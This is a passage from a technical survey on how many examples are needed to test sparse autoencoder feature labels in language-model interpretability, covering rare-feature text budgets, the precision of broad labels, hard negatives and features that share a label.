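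Kurochkin and colleagues use more examples than the transcoder test but draw them only from above the feature's median firing strength. A label that fits all the firing above the median and half of the firing below it has 75% recall but would match all 64 examples. A perfect result shows that recall is above 95% in the stronger half, but the test doesn't sample the weaker half, so overall recall could be as low as 48%. When a feature has too few examples, the test also shrinks both groups to the same smaller size, which further reduces its power.

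The smallest tests can't confirm any label on their own. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies SAEs that represent stretches of text instead of single tokens. Its judge reads four active and four inactive contexts for each of 1,000 features. A label with 50% recall matches all four active contexts 6.25% of the time, so even a perfect result can't rule out 50% recall at the 5% standard.

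Their scoring rule does handle extreme labels well. It takes the harmonic mean of the share of active contexts the label matches and the share of inactive contexts it rejects. That mean is zero if either share is zero, so a label that fits every context scores zero, as does one that fits none.

The same paper separately tests whether a feature represents a high-level concept. A judge reads ten contexts where the feature fires strongly, each from a different document, and passes the feature if one stable concept explains at least six of them and no surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase, would be enough to explain them. Using different documents avoids correlated excerpts. But six matches in ten give an interval for recall of about 0.31 to 0.83, and this applies only to strong firing. The judge also looks for the concept after seeing the examples, which makes six matches easier to find than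 they would be for a label written beforehand.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for comparing SAEs, also uses only four activating examples per feature by default. Two are the strongest available, and the pipeline draws the other two with probability proportional to firing strength. It adds ten random excerpts, for a total of 14. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring. The judge reads the label and the 14 excerpts, each 21 tokens long, then lists those on which it expects the feature to fire. An excerpt counts as active if the feature exceeds 1% of its maximum strength, and the score is the share of the 14 that the judge classifies correctly.

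Because the test has 10 random windows and only 4 activating ones, a label that fits no text at all scores 0.71 if none of the random windows activates the feature. The score therefore can't be used to measure recall, and a score of 0.8 is much less impressive than it would be on a test with equal numbers of each kind.

What a 14-window test measures depends heavily on the mix of windows. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports using the SAEBench defaults but lists two of the strongest contexts, ten drawn by firing strength and two random ones. The difference may be a changed setting or an error in the description. With 12 activating examples, a perfect result would show recall above 0.78 for the mix of strengths sampled. But a label that fits everything would score 0.86 if the feature didn't fire on either random window.

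Small samples make more sense for comparing whole dictionaries, which is SAEBench's main purpose. With 14 excerpts per label, chance gives a single label's score a standard deviation of up to about 0.1, which is too large to confirm any one label. Averaging over 1,000 features, or 14,000 judgments, reduces it to about 0.003. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test five times on one SAE with 65,000 features and got an average score of 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. Chanin calculates that the scores of two SAEs tested once each would need to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable.

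## How much text must be read before a rare feature can be tested?

To collect $k$ activating examples of a feature that fires on a share $p$ of tokens, a checker has to run about $k/p$ tokens through the model. Showing a recall above 95% takes 59 matches in a row, which requires about 59 million tokens of text if the feature fires once in a million tokens. Large dictionaries contain many features rarer than that, and published tests usually leave them out.

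### The text budget

A feature with firing rate $p$ fires $Np$ times on average in $N$ tokens, so a checker who needs $k$ examples has to read $k/p$ tokens to get that many on average. With this budget, the checker will get fewer than $k$ examples about half the time.

If a feature fires independently on each token with probability $p$, the chance that it never fires in $N$ tokens is $(1-p)^N$, or about $e^{-Np}$. This falls to 5% when $Np = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so $3/p$ tokens give a 95% chance of at least one firing. Larger samples need a proportionally smaller safety margin. A 95% chance of at least 59 firings takes about $72/p$ tokens, and the same chance of at least 200 takes about $224/p$.

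| Firing rate $p$ | 1 firing, on average | 1 firing, 95% chance | 59 firings, on average | 200 firings, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 590,000 | 2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 5.9 million | 20 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 3 million | 59 million | 200 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 30 million | 590 million | 2 billion |
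| 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 300 million | 5.9 billion | 20 billion |

Two hundred firings leave room for 40 examples to write the label and 100 others to test it, with some to spare.

All these numbers rise when a feature's firings cluster within documents. If a feature fires five times in every document where it fires at all, collecting 59 examples from different documents takes five times as much text, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one firing requires reading $15/p$ tokens instead of $3/p$.

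A single pass over the text serves all features, because it records every feature's firings. A pass of 59 million tokens yields about 59 examples of a feature that fires once in a million tokens and about 5,900 of one that fires once in 10,000. The program can keep a random few hundred firings per feature and discard the rest. The rarest feature the checker wants to test therefore determines the length of the pass. Testing features ten times rarer requires a pass ten times longer, even if it adds only a few features.

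The largest budget in the table, 20 billion tokens, is half as much text as Gao and colleagues used to train their 16-million-feature SAE. Running a language model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Processing 20 billion tokens with a 9-billion-parameter model would therefore take about ten days on one GPU that sustained $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. A model a hundred times larger would need a hundred such GPUs to finish in the same time.

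### What ten million tokens turned up

Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a large collection of web text, through Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. With SAEs of 131,000 features, about 30% of the features at each layer fired fewer than 200 times, and 15% never fired. With SAEs of 16,000 features, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times.

Features fire at very different rates. One of the larger SAEs has about 51 active features per token. If all its features fired equally often, each would fire about 3,900 times in 10 million tokens.

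These counts depended heavily on the choice of text and the length of the pieces it was split into. The researchers had used pieces of 256 tokens, but the SAE was trained on pieces of 1,024. When they switched to the longer pieces, the share of features that never fired dropped from 15% to 5%, presumably because some features respond to something much earlier in the text. When they instead kept the 256-token pieces but took them from the Pile, a collection closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% of features never fired, and 15% fired fewer than 200 times.

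The share of silent features fell from 15% to 1% with no extra tokens, so most of the features that seemed silent needed different text to activate. A checker should therefore start with text like the SAE's training data, in pieces of the same length, before running a longer pass.

### Why wider dictionaries have rarer features

Features in larger dictionaries fire less often on average, partly because the number of features active on each token grows little or not at all as the dictionary grows. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained had fewer than 300 features active per token, so the average firing rate was at most about 1 in 3,500 for the SAE with 1 million features and 1 in 112,000 for the one with 34 million.

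*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) starts from a simple model in which each concept is either present or absent and needs one unit of the SAE. Leaving out a concept reduces accuracy every time it occurs, so an SAE with $N$ units does best by representing the $N$ most common concepts. Under this model, a wider SAE adds concepts in decreasing order of frequency.

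Templeton and colleagues checked which of 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) had a feature in their SAEs. An SAE was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of features that ever fire. Their largest SAE had about 12 million such features, so its threshold was a little under once in 12 million tokens. They estimate that finding a dedicated feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take an SAE with about a billion such features.

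At the threshold, $1/p$ is about the number of working features, so finding $k$ examples of a feature requires reading about $k$ times that many tokens. For the largest Sonnet SAE, finding 59 examples would require reading about 700 million tokens. This rough estimate treats each mention of a concept as one firing, which is only approximately true.

Wider dictionaries might also cut common concepts into finer slices. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle and found that extra units kept improving the result slightly, each covering a shorter arc. In a simulation where the most common concept behaved this way, an SAE with 100 million units found only 3 million concepts. The researchers did not settle whether real SAEs do this, and when they let the points vary in strength, the SAEs stopped adding slices early. A feature that covers a thin slice takes as much text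 to find as one for a rare concept, and its label may be harder to tell from its neighbors' labels.

### Dead or only rare?

Researchers call a feature dead if it doesn't fire over a long stretch of text. Templeton and colleagues used a limit of 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues adopted it. By the $3/p$ rule, a feature that doesn't fire in 10 million tokens probably has a firing rate below 3 in 10 million. A feature that fires once in 10 million tokens on average would still count as dead 37% of the time, and one that fires once in 100 million would count as dead 90% of the time.

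In the Sonnet SAEs, the share of dead features was about 2% with 1 million features, 35% with 4 million and 65% with 34 million. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports the same trend in much smaller dictionaries. When the number of features increased from 16,384 to 65,536, the dead share rose from 1.6% to 17% for SAEs trained on one layer's residual stream, the running total that a model passes from layer to layer. For SAEs trained on the output of the same layer's attention, the part that moves information between tokens, it rose from 85% to 94%.

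Rarity can't explain all dead features, because the share of features that are dead also depends on training. Gao and colleagues found that only 7% of features were dead in their 16-million-feature SAE, but up to 90% were dead in experiments without their two remedies. One remedy starts the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. The other trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

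Some features cannot fire from the start, and reading more text does not help. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE recipe that left almost no features dead on the language model GPT-2 but 72% dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. In layers with many dead features, a few dimensions of the model's activations have large, nearly constant values. A feature that points away from this constant offset gets a negative input on every example, so it stays silent unless training revives it.

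Michaud and colleagues found some features in a 262,000-feature Gemma SAE that did not fire once in more than 250 million tokens, which puts their firing rate below about 1 in 80 million. Each pointed in nearly the same direction as a feature that did fire, so they look more like leftovers from training than detectors of something very rare.

### What published averages leave out

A test that needs activating examples has to skip features with too few of them, so its average score covers only the features it tested. How much this matters varies a lot.

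Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) studied image models in *From Activation to Intervention*. They removed dead features and almost dead ones, which they defined as firing at a rate below 1 in 10 million. They also removed very common features and those with too much of their activity on image backgrounds. From the rest, they drew 1,000 features that could each supply five suitable pairs of test images. At most 600 of 16,384 features were almost dead, so removing them can hardly have changed the averages. Requiring five pairs may have excluded other features.

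The losses are much larger in wide dictionaries. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with 1 million and could analyze 2,061. They required each feature to have at least 15 activating examples, and at least 90% of its examples to still activate it when cut to short snippets. Across their Gemma SAEs, the share of features excluded rose from 51% with 65,000 features to 79% with 1 million. Their breakdown attributes these exclusions to the snippet requirement, so the figures measure dependence on long context more than rarity. For the features that passed, an average of 92% to 94% of newly written texts activated the feature in the narrower SAEs, and 85% to 87% in the widest. Those averages cover about half of the features tested in the narrower SAEs and a fifth in the widest.

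Some papers filter features before sampling, so the reported sample size does not reflect the filtering. *ScopeSAE* (2026) averages its interpretability score over 100 random features, but draws them only from those that meet minimums for activation strength and number of contexts. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows the SAEBench procedure, which discards features that have no firings left after the strongest examples are set aside. It collects more than 100 candidates per group so that 100 remain, which in effect replaces very rare features with more common ones.

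The choice of frequency range can change a study's result. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines another model of protein structure and samples features between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency. An earlier version of the study used more frequent features, and almost none were clearly interpretable. In the lower range, 61 of 141 features did better than chance at the 5% level.

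Features too rare to test don't necessarily have worse labels. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between how often features fired and how well their labels scored. One of its best-labeled features fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples. Its label, about a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the muscle under the lungs), scored 0.97 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But 159 examples are plenty for a test, and no such study can include features that hardly ever fire. The average score for testable features could therefore be too high or too low for the rest.

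### Text chosen to contain the concept

A checker can read less text by choosing passages where the feature is likely to fire, but the measured recall then applies only to those passages.

Suppose chemistry papers make up 0.1% of a general collection, and a feature labeled "the element hafnium" fires once in 100,000 tokens of chemistry and once in 100 million tokens of everything else. Reading 5.9 million tokens of chemistry papers yields 59 examples, and all of them may be about hafnium. But the other text is 999 times as large, so it contains about half of the feature's firings. If none of those are about hafnium, the label's true recall is about 50%, while the estimate from the chemistry sample would be 100%.

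The correction is to weight each source by its share of the feature's firings:

$$\text{recall} = \sum_s w_s r_s,$$

where $r_s$ is the recall within source $s$ and $w_s$ is the share of all firings that come from it. Estimating $w_s$ and $r_s$ for the rest of the collection brings back the original cost. Collecting 59 examples outside chemistry would take 5.9 billion tokens, and even a 95% chance of one would take 300 million. Targeted text is therefore good for showing that a label fits in one field, or for finding mistakes there, but it can't establish recall in general. Text written by a language model is another source, with biases of its own.

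van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, labeled and scored the same features separately on four collections: the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia and computer code. For Pythia-160M, the number of features with at least one activating example ranged from 258 on the Pile to 215 on Wikipedia. For the larger Apertus-8B, requiring ten examples removed 51% of the features. Each collection had only 320,000 tokens, enough for a 95% chance of one firing only if a feature fires at least once in about 107,000 tokens.

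Scores also changed with the collection of text. Stable differences between features accounted for only 15% of the variation in detection scores on Pythia and 41% on Apertus. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that a feature may really behave differently in code than in encyclopedia articles. They also attribute part of the variation to which examples the sample happened to contain, because agreement was poor even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. Unless the samples are large, a different score on a targeted collection is therefore weak evidence that the label fits differently there.

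### A third verdict

Some features have so few examples in a corpus that even a perfect result could not confirm their labels. It is better to give these features a third verdict, "untestable on this corpus", than to count them as rejected or drop them. Counting them as rejected treats missing text as evidence against the label, and dropping them makes the dictionary look smaller than it is.

A clearly wrong label should still be rejected when its feature has few examples, because rejection can take fewer examples than confirmation. A label with 90% recall would match neither of two independent examples only 1% of the time. Two examples can therefore be enough to reject a label, but not to confirm it.

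A checker could improve the results by classing awkward features as untestable. Fixing the required recall, the number of examples and the text before any judging prevents this. The report should also give the length of the pieces of text, since the verdict depends on it. If the checker requires 200 firings, about 30% of the features in the larger Gemma SAE are untestable on 10 million tokens of RedPajama, but only 15% on the same amount of the Pile.

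Unlike a rejection, this verdict comes with an estimate of how much more text is needed to change it. A feature that fired 20 times in 10 million tokens should reach 59 firings after about 20 million more. One that never fired in 10 million tokens would probably need a pass of at least 200 million tokens, if it can fire at all.

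## How many non-activating examples are needed when a feature rarely fires?

To show that a label's precision is above one half, a checker needs about $3/(fr)$ random non-activating examples, none of which match the label. Here $f$ is the share of excerpts on which the feature fires, and $r$ is the label's recall. If the feature fires on one excerpt in 10,000 and recall is 90%, a judge has to read about 33,000 non-activating examples. Such examples are plentiful, but the published tests described above use 100 or fewer.

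### A high score with a precision below 1%

The earlier formula for label precision follows from Bayes' rule. Dividing label precision by the probability that the feature is silent on a matching excerpt gives a simpler form, where $q$ is the false-positive rate:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{r}{q}.$$

The first factor on the right is the odds that the feature fires on a random excerpt. The second is how many times more often the label matches activating text than non-activating text. For a rare feature, the first factor is tiny, so the second must be very large for their product to be large.

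Suppose a feature fires on one excerpt in 10,000, and its label has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The balanced score is the average of the 90% recall and the 99% true-negative rate, or 94.5%. In a million excerpts, the feature fires on 100, and 90 of those match the label. It does not fire on the other 999,900, but 1% of those, or 9,999, also match. The feature therefore fires on only 90 of the 10,089 matching excerpts, so the label's precision is 0.9%.

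Precision reaches 50% only if at most 90 of the 999,900 silent excerpts are false matches, a false-positive rate of about 9 in 100,000. That is less than a hundredth of the rate in the example. The balanced score would then be 95.0%, so it can rise by just half a percentage point while precision rises from under 1% to 50%. A test with 100 examples of each kind is far too small to detect that half-point increase.

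### The rule of three

Huang and colleagues show how easily a small random sample can miss that a label is too broad. In their example, a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001", which has a precision of about 50%. The automated score they examined used five random excerpts and five that strongly activated the neuron. If "2001" occurs in 0.1% of excerpts, the chance that a random sample includes it is about 0.5% with five excerpts and still only about 10% with 100.

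The calculation that gave $3/p$ tokens for seeing a rare feature fire also applies to false matches. If a checker reads $n$ random non-activating examples and finds none that match the label, the false-positive rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Drug regulators rely on the same rule, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If a side effect doesn't appear in any of 3,000 trial patients, its risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, though it may be much lower. Similarly, a label that matches none of 100 non-activating examples could have a false-positive rate anywhere from zero to 3%.

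The table below gives the number of silent examples needed to show that a label's precision is above a chosen level, if none of the examples match the label. It assumes a recall of 90%.

| Firing rate per excerpt | Precision above 10% | Precision above 50% | Precision above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37 | 330 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 370 | 3,300 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,700 | 33,000 | 300,000 |
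| 1 in 100,000 | 37,000 | 330,000 | 3 million |

With 100 non-activating examples, even a perfect result can show that a label's precision is above one half only if the feature fires on at least 3% of excerpts. If the feature fires on one in 10,000 excerpts, the same result shows only that precision is above 0.3%.

Requiring no matches also rejects some good labels. A label with 90% precision in the 1-in-10,000 case has a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. It would match none of 33,000 non-activating examples 72% of the time. Allowing one match raises the number of examples needed to about 53,000, and the same label would then pass 90% of the time. These figures assume the judge never reports a match by mistake.

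At the price Paulo and colleagues give for a Llama 70B judge, having it read 33,000 examples costs about $2 per label. For a million labels, that comes to about $2 million, compared with $5,900 for 100 examples each. Checkers can use fewer examples by choosing non-activating ones that resemble the activating ones, but the rule of three applies only to examples chosen at random.

A perfect result also doesn't show whether the label holds for other kinds of text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in a collection, the label "Tom" has perfect precision there. Non-activating examples from that collection would not reveal the missing condition, however many were tested.

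### Rates per token and per excerpt

The precision formula works only if all three rates use the same unit. Researchers often report firing rates per token, but judges read whole excerpts. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for instance, an excerpt counts as active if the feature fires on any of its tokens.

Let $p$ be the firing rate per token, $L$ the number of tokens in an excerpt, and $m$ the average number of firings in an excerpt that has at least one. The average excerpt contains $pL$ firings, so the firing rate per excerpt is

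$$f = \frac{pL}{m}.$$

If firings are independent of each other, $f$ is $1-(1-p)^L$, which is close to $pL$ for a rare feature.

If a feature fires on one token in 10,000 and rarely fires twice in the same 32-token excerpt, it is active on about 0.32% of the excerpts a judge reads. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, label precision is about 22%. If the feature instead fires five times in each active excerpt, it is active on only 0.064% of excerpts, and precision drops to about 5%. Using the token rate in place of the excerpt rate would wrongly give a precision of 0.9%.

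The choice of unit changes the required sample size by the same factor. Showing that precision is above one half takes about 1,000 non-activating examples in the first case and 5,200 in the second, whereas using the token rate would give 33,000.

Tian and colleagues used a cutoff of 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens. A feature at that cutoff fires on about one token in 133,000, or in about one 32-token excerpt in 4,200 if each active excerpt contains one firing. Showing that its label has a precision above one half would take about 14,000 non-activating examples.

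Longer excerpts raise the firing rate but don't necessarily improve precision, because a longer passage is also more likely to match the label by accident. They can also hide errors. If the first sentence of a 256-token passage matches the label but the feature fires on something unrelated in the last sentence, the test would count that as agreement. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the excerpt length.

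### Error bounds for rare concepts

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng reach similar numbers by a more general route in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They calculate how far a score measured on $n$ random examples can be from its true value. For accuracy, the share of examples on which the unit's firing agrees with the presence of the concept, the error is at most

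$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For an error of 0.05 with 95% probability, $n$ is 738.

The same bound holds for three other scores, but $n$ then counts only some of the examples:

- for label recall, those that activate the unit;
- for label precision, those that contain the concept;
- for intersection over union (IoU), those that do either. IoU is the number of examples that do both divided by the number that do at least one.

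The paper uses "recall" for what is here label precision, and "precision" for label recall.

AUROC, another common score, is the probability that the unit is more active on a random example with the concept than on a random example without it. Its bound also depends on $\rho$, the share of examples that contain the concept:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}.$$

If half the examples contain the concept, an error of 0.05 requires about 3,000 examples. If one in 1,000 does, it requires about 740,000.

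| Score | Random examples if the concept is in half of them | Random examples if it is in 0.1% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 738 | 738 |
| Label precision | About 1,500 | About 740,000 |
| AUROC | About 3,000 | About 740,000 |

These bounds hold for any true value, so they are conservative. Under the normal approximation, measuring a label precision of 90% to within 0.05 takes about 140 matching examples, which means drawing about 140,000 random ones if the concept is in 0.1% of them. The bounds also assume the researcher chose the concept in advance. To cover picking the best of 1,000 candidate concepts, the paper divides $\delta$ by 1,000, which raises the required number of examples from 738 to about 2,100.

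Yan and colleagues checked the pattern by simulating 1,000 random datasets for each of two settings. When the unit fired on 5% of examples and the concept also occurred in 5%, accuracy had the smallest errors, followed by AUROC, while label precision, label recall and IoU had similar errors. When the unit still fired on 5% of examples but the concept occurred in only 0.1%, accuracy again had the smallest errors, and the errors for AUROC and label precision were much larger than those for label recall and IoU.

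The paper suggests switching to another score when AUROC converges too slowly, but a score can have a small error and still be uninformative. With the rare concept, the true accuracy was 95.08%, but a label that matched nothing would have scored 95%, because the unit doesn't fire on 95% of the examples. Label recall and IoU were both about 1.8%, and estimates of values that close to zero can't vary much in absolute terms. But with 1,000 examples, about 50 would activate the unit, and the typical error in label recall would be about as large as the recall itself. Label precision was 90%, and 1,000 examples would contain only about one instance of the concept to estimate it from.

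### Which scores fall when a label is too broad

Some scores hardly change when a label becomes too broad, so a larger sample helps little. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scores detect labels that are too broad or too narrow. Their extra-labels test starts with the correct concept for a unit and marks more examples as matching, at random, until the number of matches doubles. Their missing-labels test removes half of the matches at random. Both changes make the label worse, so a good score should fall.

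They ran both tests on real units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that fire exactly when a concept is present. The table shows how often each score fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall by that much more than 90% of the time in all four columns. F1 is the harmonic mean of label recall and label precision, so it is low if either is low.

| Score | Extra labels, real units | Extra labels, simulated units | Missing labels, real units | Missing labels, simulated units |
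|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 54% | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 99.8% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 99.8% | 100% | 94% | 100% |

Balanced accuracy is the same as the balanced score. Only five scores passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues found that adding a constant to every activation made cosine similarity useless for finding the right concept, and they recommend correlation instead.

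The 60% for balanced accuracy is an average over five firing rates. Balanced accuracy always fell by enough at rates of about 50%, 10% and 1%, but never at 0.1% or 0.01%, because the drop shrinks with the firing rate. If a unit fires on a share $f$ of examples, doubling the number of examples its label matches adds false matches on a share $f/(1-f)$ of the silent ones, and balanced accuracy falls by half of that. The drop is 0.056 when the unit fires on 10% of examples, but only 0.00005 when it fires on one in 10,000, where a label that fits twice as much text as it should would still score 99.995%. F1 falls by a third and IoU by half at any firing rate.

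The extra examples covered by an overly broad label aren't random in practice, so Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced image classes with broader categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. On 1,000 units that each respond to a single class, F1 and IoU fell 99.8% of the time. Balanced accuracy fell 65% of the time, compared with 0% for random extra labels on the same units, probably because a real category is often much more than twice as large as one of its classes. So balanced accuracy may detect a very broad label but miss a moderately broad one.

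Switching to F1 doesn't help if the test set still has equal numbers of activating and silent examples. The label from the first example, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, would have an F1 of about 0.94 on such a set, but only 0.018 at the feature's natural firing rate. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same problem with correlation, which passed the extra-labels test on real units 99.9% of the time with ordinary random sampling, but only 60% of the time when half the sample consisted of the strongest activations. They note that correcting for the uneven sampling can fix this.

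*SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial service that flags harmful messages, shows one way to make the correction. It measures the service's recall and false-positive rate on balanced sets, then calculates what precision would be if 1%, 5% or 10% of messages were harmful. For a cautious estimate, it uses the lower confidence limit for recall and the upper limit for the false-positive rate.

The same method applies to a label that matches 90 of 100 activating examples and none of 100 silent ones. The simple estimate of its precision is 100%, because there were no false matches in the test. But if the feature fires on one excerpt in 10,000, the cautious lower bound is 0.2%, so the test hardly narrows the range of possible precision.

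### When a broad label is good enough

One objection is that precision across a whole corpus is too strict a standard. In the first example, an excerpt that matches the label is 89 times as likely to activate the feature as a random excerpt, even though precision is only 0.9%. A reader also learns something true from a label such as "computer code" when the feature fires only on misspelled variable names.

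Whether this is enough depends on how people use the label. Someone who sees the feature fire and wants to know what is in the text needs high recall, and precision doesn't matter. A broad label will be vaguer than a narrow one, but it will be correct.

Broad labels can also work well for removing a pattern from text. Dugan and colleagues trained SAEs on models that detect AI-written text, then built simpler detectors from features with high-scoring labels. In an informal check, they had language models turn some of the labels into search patterns. About half predicted firing almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

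The labels were still useful. Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite documents to remove whatever each label described, then compared the change in the detector's output with the feature's calculated importance. The correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for more varied text. A label can be too broad and still work for this purpose. If a feature fires only on "Tom" after "Hello" but is labeled "Tom", removing every "Tom" also removes the ones that activate the feature.

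Writing text that activates a feature is much harder when its label is broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that responds to the programming language Dart but that Neuronpedia, a public feature database, labeled as web development instructions. Texts written from that label did not activate the feature, while texts written from a label that named Dart activated it strongly.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with a feature that was labeled "belt" but responds to the phrase "under someone's belt". One score, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how well a feature's activity distinguishes text written to match its label from random text. For the paper's own labels, this score averaged 0.57 in a dictionary of 16,000 features and 0.46 in one of 65,000. A second score, which uses existing text to measure whether strong firing is specific to the concept,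 fell only from 0.69 to 0.66. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes precise labels harder to write.

Broad labels are also a problem when researchers use them to identify a feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features from two language models that people had labeled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 101 features across 18 layers were labeled "plural nouns". If a researcher says that a model uses a "plural nouns" feature for some task, readers can't tell which feature that is. The annotators noted that some of the 101 features were active in algebra or scientific contexts, which suggests that the label was too broad for them. Sharing a label is not by itself evidence of low precision, since features in different layers could all respond to every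 plural noun.

High precision matters most to someone who relies on a feature not firing, such as a company that screens messages with the "harmful requests" feature. The checker should sample from the messages the company receives, where the feature may fire far more often than on general web text. Suppose it fires on 1% of them and label recall is 90%. Checking about 330 messages on which the feature doesn't fire, and finding none that match the label, would show that the feature catches more than half of the harmful messages. Showing that it catches more than 90% would take about 3,000.

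## Which examples tell the most per check?

Checkers find a label's mistakes fastest among non-activating excerpts that resemble the activating ones. If a label wrongly matches one non-activating excerpt in 500, a checker would read about 500 random excerpts to find a false match, but might find one in every five similar excerpts. Because false matches are so much more common among similar excerpts, a checker has to know how likely each excerpt was to enter the sample to estimate the rate in the whole collection.

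### Near misses

If a feature fires on "stop" only in phrases such as "don't stop", the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. Only excerpts that use "stop" in other ways can expose the error, and a small random sample may include none. If the sample were instead fifty excerpts that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature, the label would wrongly match all of them.

EleutherAI uses the same feature to illustrate the opposite error. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow if the feature also fires on "won't stop". Only activating examples can reveal this error, because the label correctly rejects hard negatives.

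A checker usually doesn't know in advance what is wrong with a label, so the search for near misses has to be automatic. EleutherAI looked for the target feature's neighbors, which are features with similar decoder directions. Large dictionaries often split one concept among several features, so text that activates a neighbor is likely to be close to what the label describes. But neighbors also tend to activate on the same text as the target, which EleutherAI's first version did not fully account for. Keeping only excerpts on which the target does not activate fixes this with almost no extra work, because the pass over the text has already recorded the target's activations.

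*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* selects its hard negatives this way. A judge model rates how well a label fits each excerpt. The label's score is the AUROC, which is the probability that a random activating example gets a higher rating than a random non-activating one. The test covered 100 randomly chosen features from one SAE for each of eight language models. With one model writing the labels and another judging, the average score was 0.79 against random negatives and 0.68 against hard ones. Chance is 0.5, so hard negatives reduced the labels' margin over chance by about 40%. With the two models' roles swapped, the averages were 0.76 and 0.68.

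With the first pair of roles, hard negatives also removed the gap between the SAEs. Labels for Gemma-2-9B features scored 0.83 against random negatives and those for GPT-2 features scored 0.75, but both scored 0.68 against hard negatives.

Features with similar decoder directions don't necessarily fire on similar text. For the 100 features with the most effect on Qwen-2.5-7B's predictions, the score in one of the two role assignments was higher against hard negatives (0.63) than against random ones (0.59). This may be because the encoder, not the decoder, determines when a feature fires.

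Another approach is to search for hard negatives, sentences whose text closely resembles the activating ones but which don't activate the feature, as Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) do in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. They argue that automated labels tend to be too broad and to overlook features that respond to several unrelated things. Testing on hard negatives exposed biases in existing labeling methods. They also improved label quality by having the explainer write each label as a set of separate components and refine it through a branching series of revisions. A checker who shows hard negatives to the explainer needs a fresh set for the test, for the same reason that activating examples have to be new.

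A third source of examples is activating text with small changes. EleutherAI suggests replacing the token that activates the feature with a synonym that doesn't. If "don't stop" activates a feature and "don't quit" doesn't, the label "encouragement to continue" is too broad. EleutherAI also warns that language models are not good at writing text that almost contains a concept, so someone has to check these examples.

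Counterexamples of this kind matter most when a label names something abstract. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seem to respond to reasoning. They inserted individual tokens into other text to see whether the tokens alone activated a feature, and had a language model write counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that SAEs can favor simple patterns that merely occur alongside reasoning. Random web text would probably not have separated these patterns from reasoning, because most of it contains neither.

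All three sources estimate how often a label wrongly matches one kind of near miss. A single clear false match shows that the label is not exact. But 30 false matches in 50 hard negatives could come from a label that is wrong on 1% of the collection or on one excerpt in a million.

### Features that share a label

Sometimes a label fits a feature's neighbors because they have the same label. Of the 722 hand-labeled features that McCann examined, 82% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 40% shared it with at least nine others. McCann calculates that someone trying to identify a feature from its label alone would face, on average, about as much uncertainty as in a choice among seven equally likely features.

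Of the 106 labels that people used more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers, where sharing a label may be harmless. Repeats within a layer are more suspicious. For example, ten features labeled "she" all come from the same component of one layer. If they fire on different text, the label leaves out how they differ.

McCann proposes a discrimination score to test for this:

1. Find the eight features whose firing overlaps most with the target's.
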